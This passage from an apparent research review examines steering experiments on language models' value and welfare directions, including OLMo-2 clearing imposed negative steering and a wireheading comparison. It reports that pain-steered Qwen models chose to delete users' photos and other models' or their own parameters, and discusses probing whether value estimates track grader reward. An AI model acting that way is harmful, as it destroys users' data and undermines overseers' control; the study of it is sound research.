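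The zone's value could still be more than a belief. It influenced the model's choice, and a person can want to go to a restaurant because a friend enjoyed it. But the model's choice doesn't seem to depend on a memory that its own state was good.

### Removing a bad state

In their last experiment, Berg and Kaiser let OLMo-2-32B control the steering. They first applied an unexplained "adjustment" to the model and let it observe its own writing. Then they gave it one tool to apply the adjustment to its next reply and another to clear it. Each conversation had eight rounds, and from the second round on, the researchers applied the steering unless the model intervened.

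| Steering imposed | Share of rounds in which the model cleared it |
|---|---|
| Strongly negative | About 35% |
| Half as negative | About 21% |
| Random direction | About 7% |
| Positive | 4–5% |

The model did not use positive steering to the same degree. On the first offer, before the researchers had imposed any steering, it applied the strongest positive steering to itself in 13.5% of 200 conversations. Models that had experienced no steering used the tool in 10%, a difference that could easily be chance.

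The tool that applied the adjustment resembles the button that set the corridor agent's reward to maximum, because it lets the model enter a pleasant state without doing a task. A model that pursued such states for their own sake should use the tool often, and this one didn't. But the experiment is weak evidence about wireheading, because the steering direction came from passages about soup, hiking and overdue work, and nobody has shown that it represents reward.

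Removing the negative steering looks more like acting on a desire. Williams had complained that earlier studies didn't test whether a model acts to change its own state, as a person with a headache takes a painkiller. OLMo-2 did act this way. In one conversation, it wrote that it had no personal experiences and cleared the steering in the same reply.

However, the steered model could also read its own output. Berg and Kaiser acknowledge that this experiment doesn't separate the effect of the words from the effect of the hidden state, and that they ran it on only one model. A model that detects that its replies have become bleak or incoherent has a reason to reset itself even if it doesn't mind the hidden state.

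Negative steering can also make a model press buttons that bring no relief. *The Pain Axis* (Tagliabue, Dung and Berg, 2026) built a direction for pain and steered models along it while offering them buttons. Steered versions of Qwen 2.5 chose to delete the user's photos, another model's parameters or their own in 51–94% of trials, compared with 0–5% without steering. They did so even when they got nothing in return. The 32-billion-parameter version pressed a harmful button 94% of the time when it had to press either that or a harmless one.

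Tagliabue and colleagues conclude that steering disrupted the models' avoidance of harm more than it made them try to escape. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026) reports that the model never took the harmful option when the context alone raised its reading on the pain axis. A model may therefore behave differently under steering than when it reaches a similar reading without it.

OLMo-2 cleared negative steering more selectively than this, since its response depended on the strength and sign of the steering. An experimenter could test whether the steering merely disrupts the model by adding a third tool that does nothing. If the model called that tool as often as the reset tool under negative steering, its use of the reset tool would no longer look like an attempt to escape the steering.

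### Do the directions measure the same thing?

The researchers built their measures from different contrasts and found different effects, so these results together don't show that language models have a single value function that tracks success, drives choice and feels good or bad.

| Study | Low end | High end | What changed when researchers intervened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | The answer will be wrong | The answer will be right | Accuracy in reasoning |
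| Jiang and colleagues | Text before it meets a known requirement | Text after it meets the requirement | Backtracking, confidence, comments in code |
| Han and colleagues | Moves onto Mold | Moves onto Gold | Backtracking, confidence, refusals, emotional tone |
| Berg and Kaiser | Unpleasant first-person passages | Pleasant first-person passages | Choice of zone, removal of steering |
| Gilg and colleagues | Tasks the model turns down | Tasks the model picks | Choice of task |

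The first three rows concern success at a task, and the fourth concerns emotional tone. The two often go together, since people write cheerfully about success and gloomily about failure. But a model writing an excellent tragic scene should have a high expectation of success and a negative emotional tone, while a model that has detected a mistake in the cheerful proof it is writing should have a low expectation of success and a positive tone. Readings from both kinds of text would show whether a direction tracks success or emotional tone.

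The closest thing to a measurement of the overlap is Han and colleagues' comparison of their welfare axis with the main axis of emotion directions like those in Claude. In Sofroniew and colleagues' study, this emotion axis has a correlation of 0.81 with people's ratings of how pleasant or unpleasant each emotion is. Williams reports that the cosine between the emotion axis and the welfare axis was only +0.12, where 1 means the directions are identical, 0 unrelated and −1 opposite.

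The welfare axis and the emotion axis have a cosine of 0.12, which is small but larger than chance would usually produce. Two random directions in a space with about 2,500 dimensions usually have a cosine within 0.04 of zero. Gold also fell on the pleasant side of the emotion axis and Mold on the unpleasant side, which was not true in models without maze training. Still, steering a model by 10 units along the welfare axis moves it only 1.2 units along the emotion axis, so evidence that one axis drives choice is not enough to show that the other does.

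Steering a model along either the value axis or the welfare axis changes its backtracking and confidence, but this doesn't show that the two axes are the same. Different directions can have the same effect on behavior, just as braking and running out of fuel can both stop a car. To find out whether the axes are the same, the researchers would have to build both in one model and compare them.

The same model could also be used to test whether the value estimate is about reward or about the task. The study of OpenAI's o3 trained two copies of a model to hold opposite beliefs about what its grader rewards, but looked only at behavior. An experimenter could read the value axis in two such copies as they wrote the same program. If the reading was higher for whatever each copy believed the grader rewards, that would suggest the estimate is about reward. If it depended only on whether the program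 worked, that would suggest the estimate is about the task.
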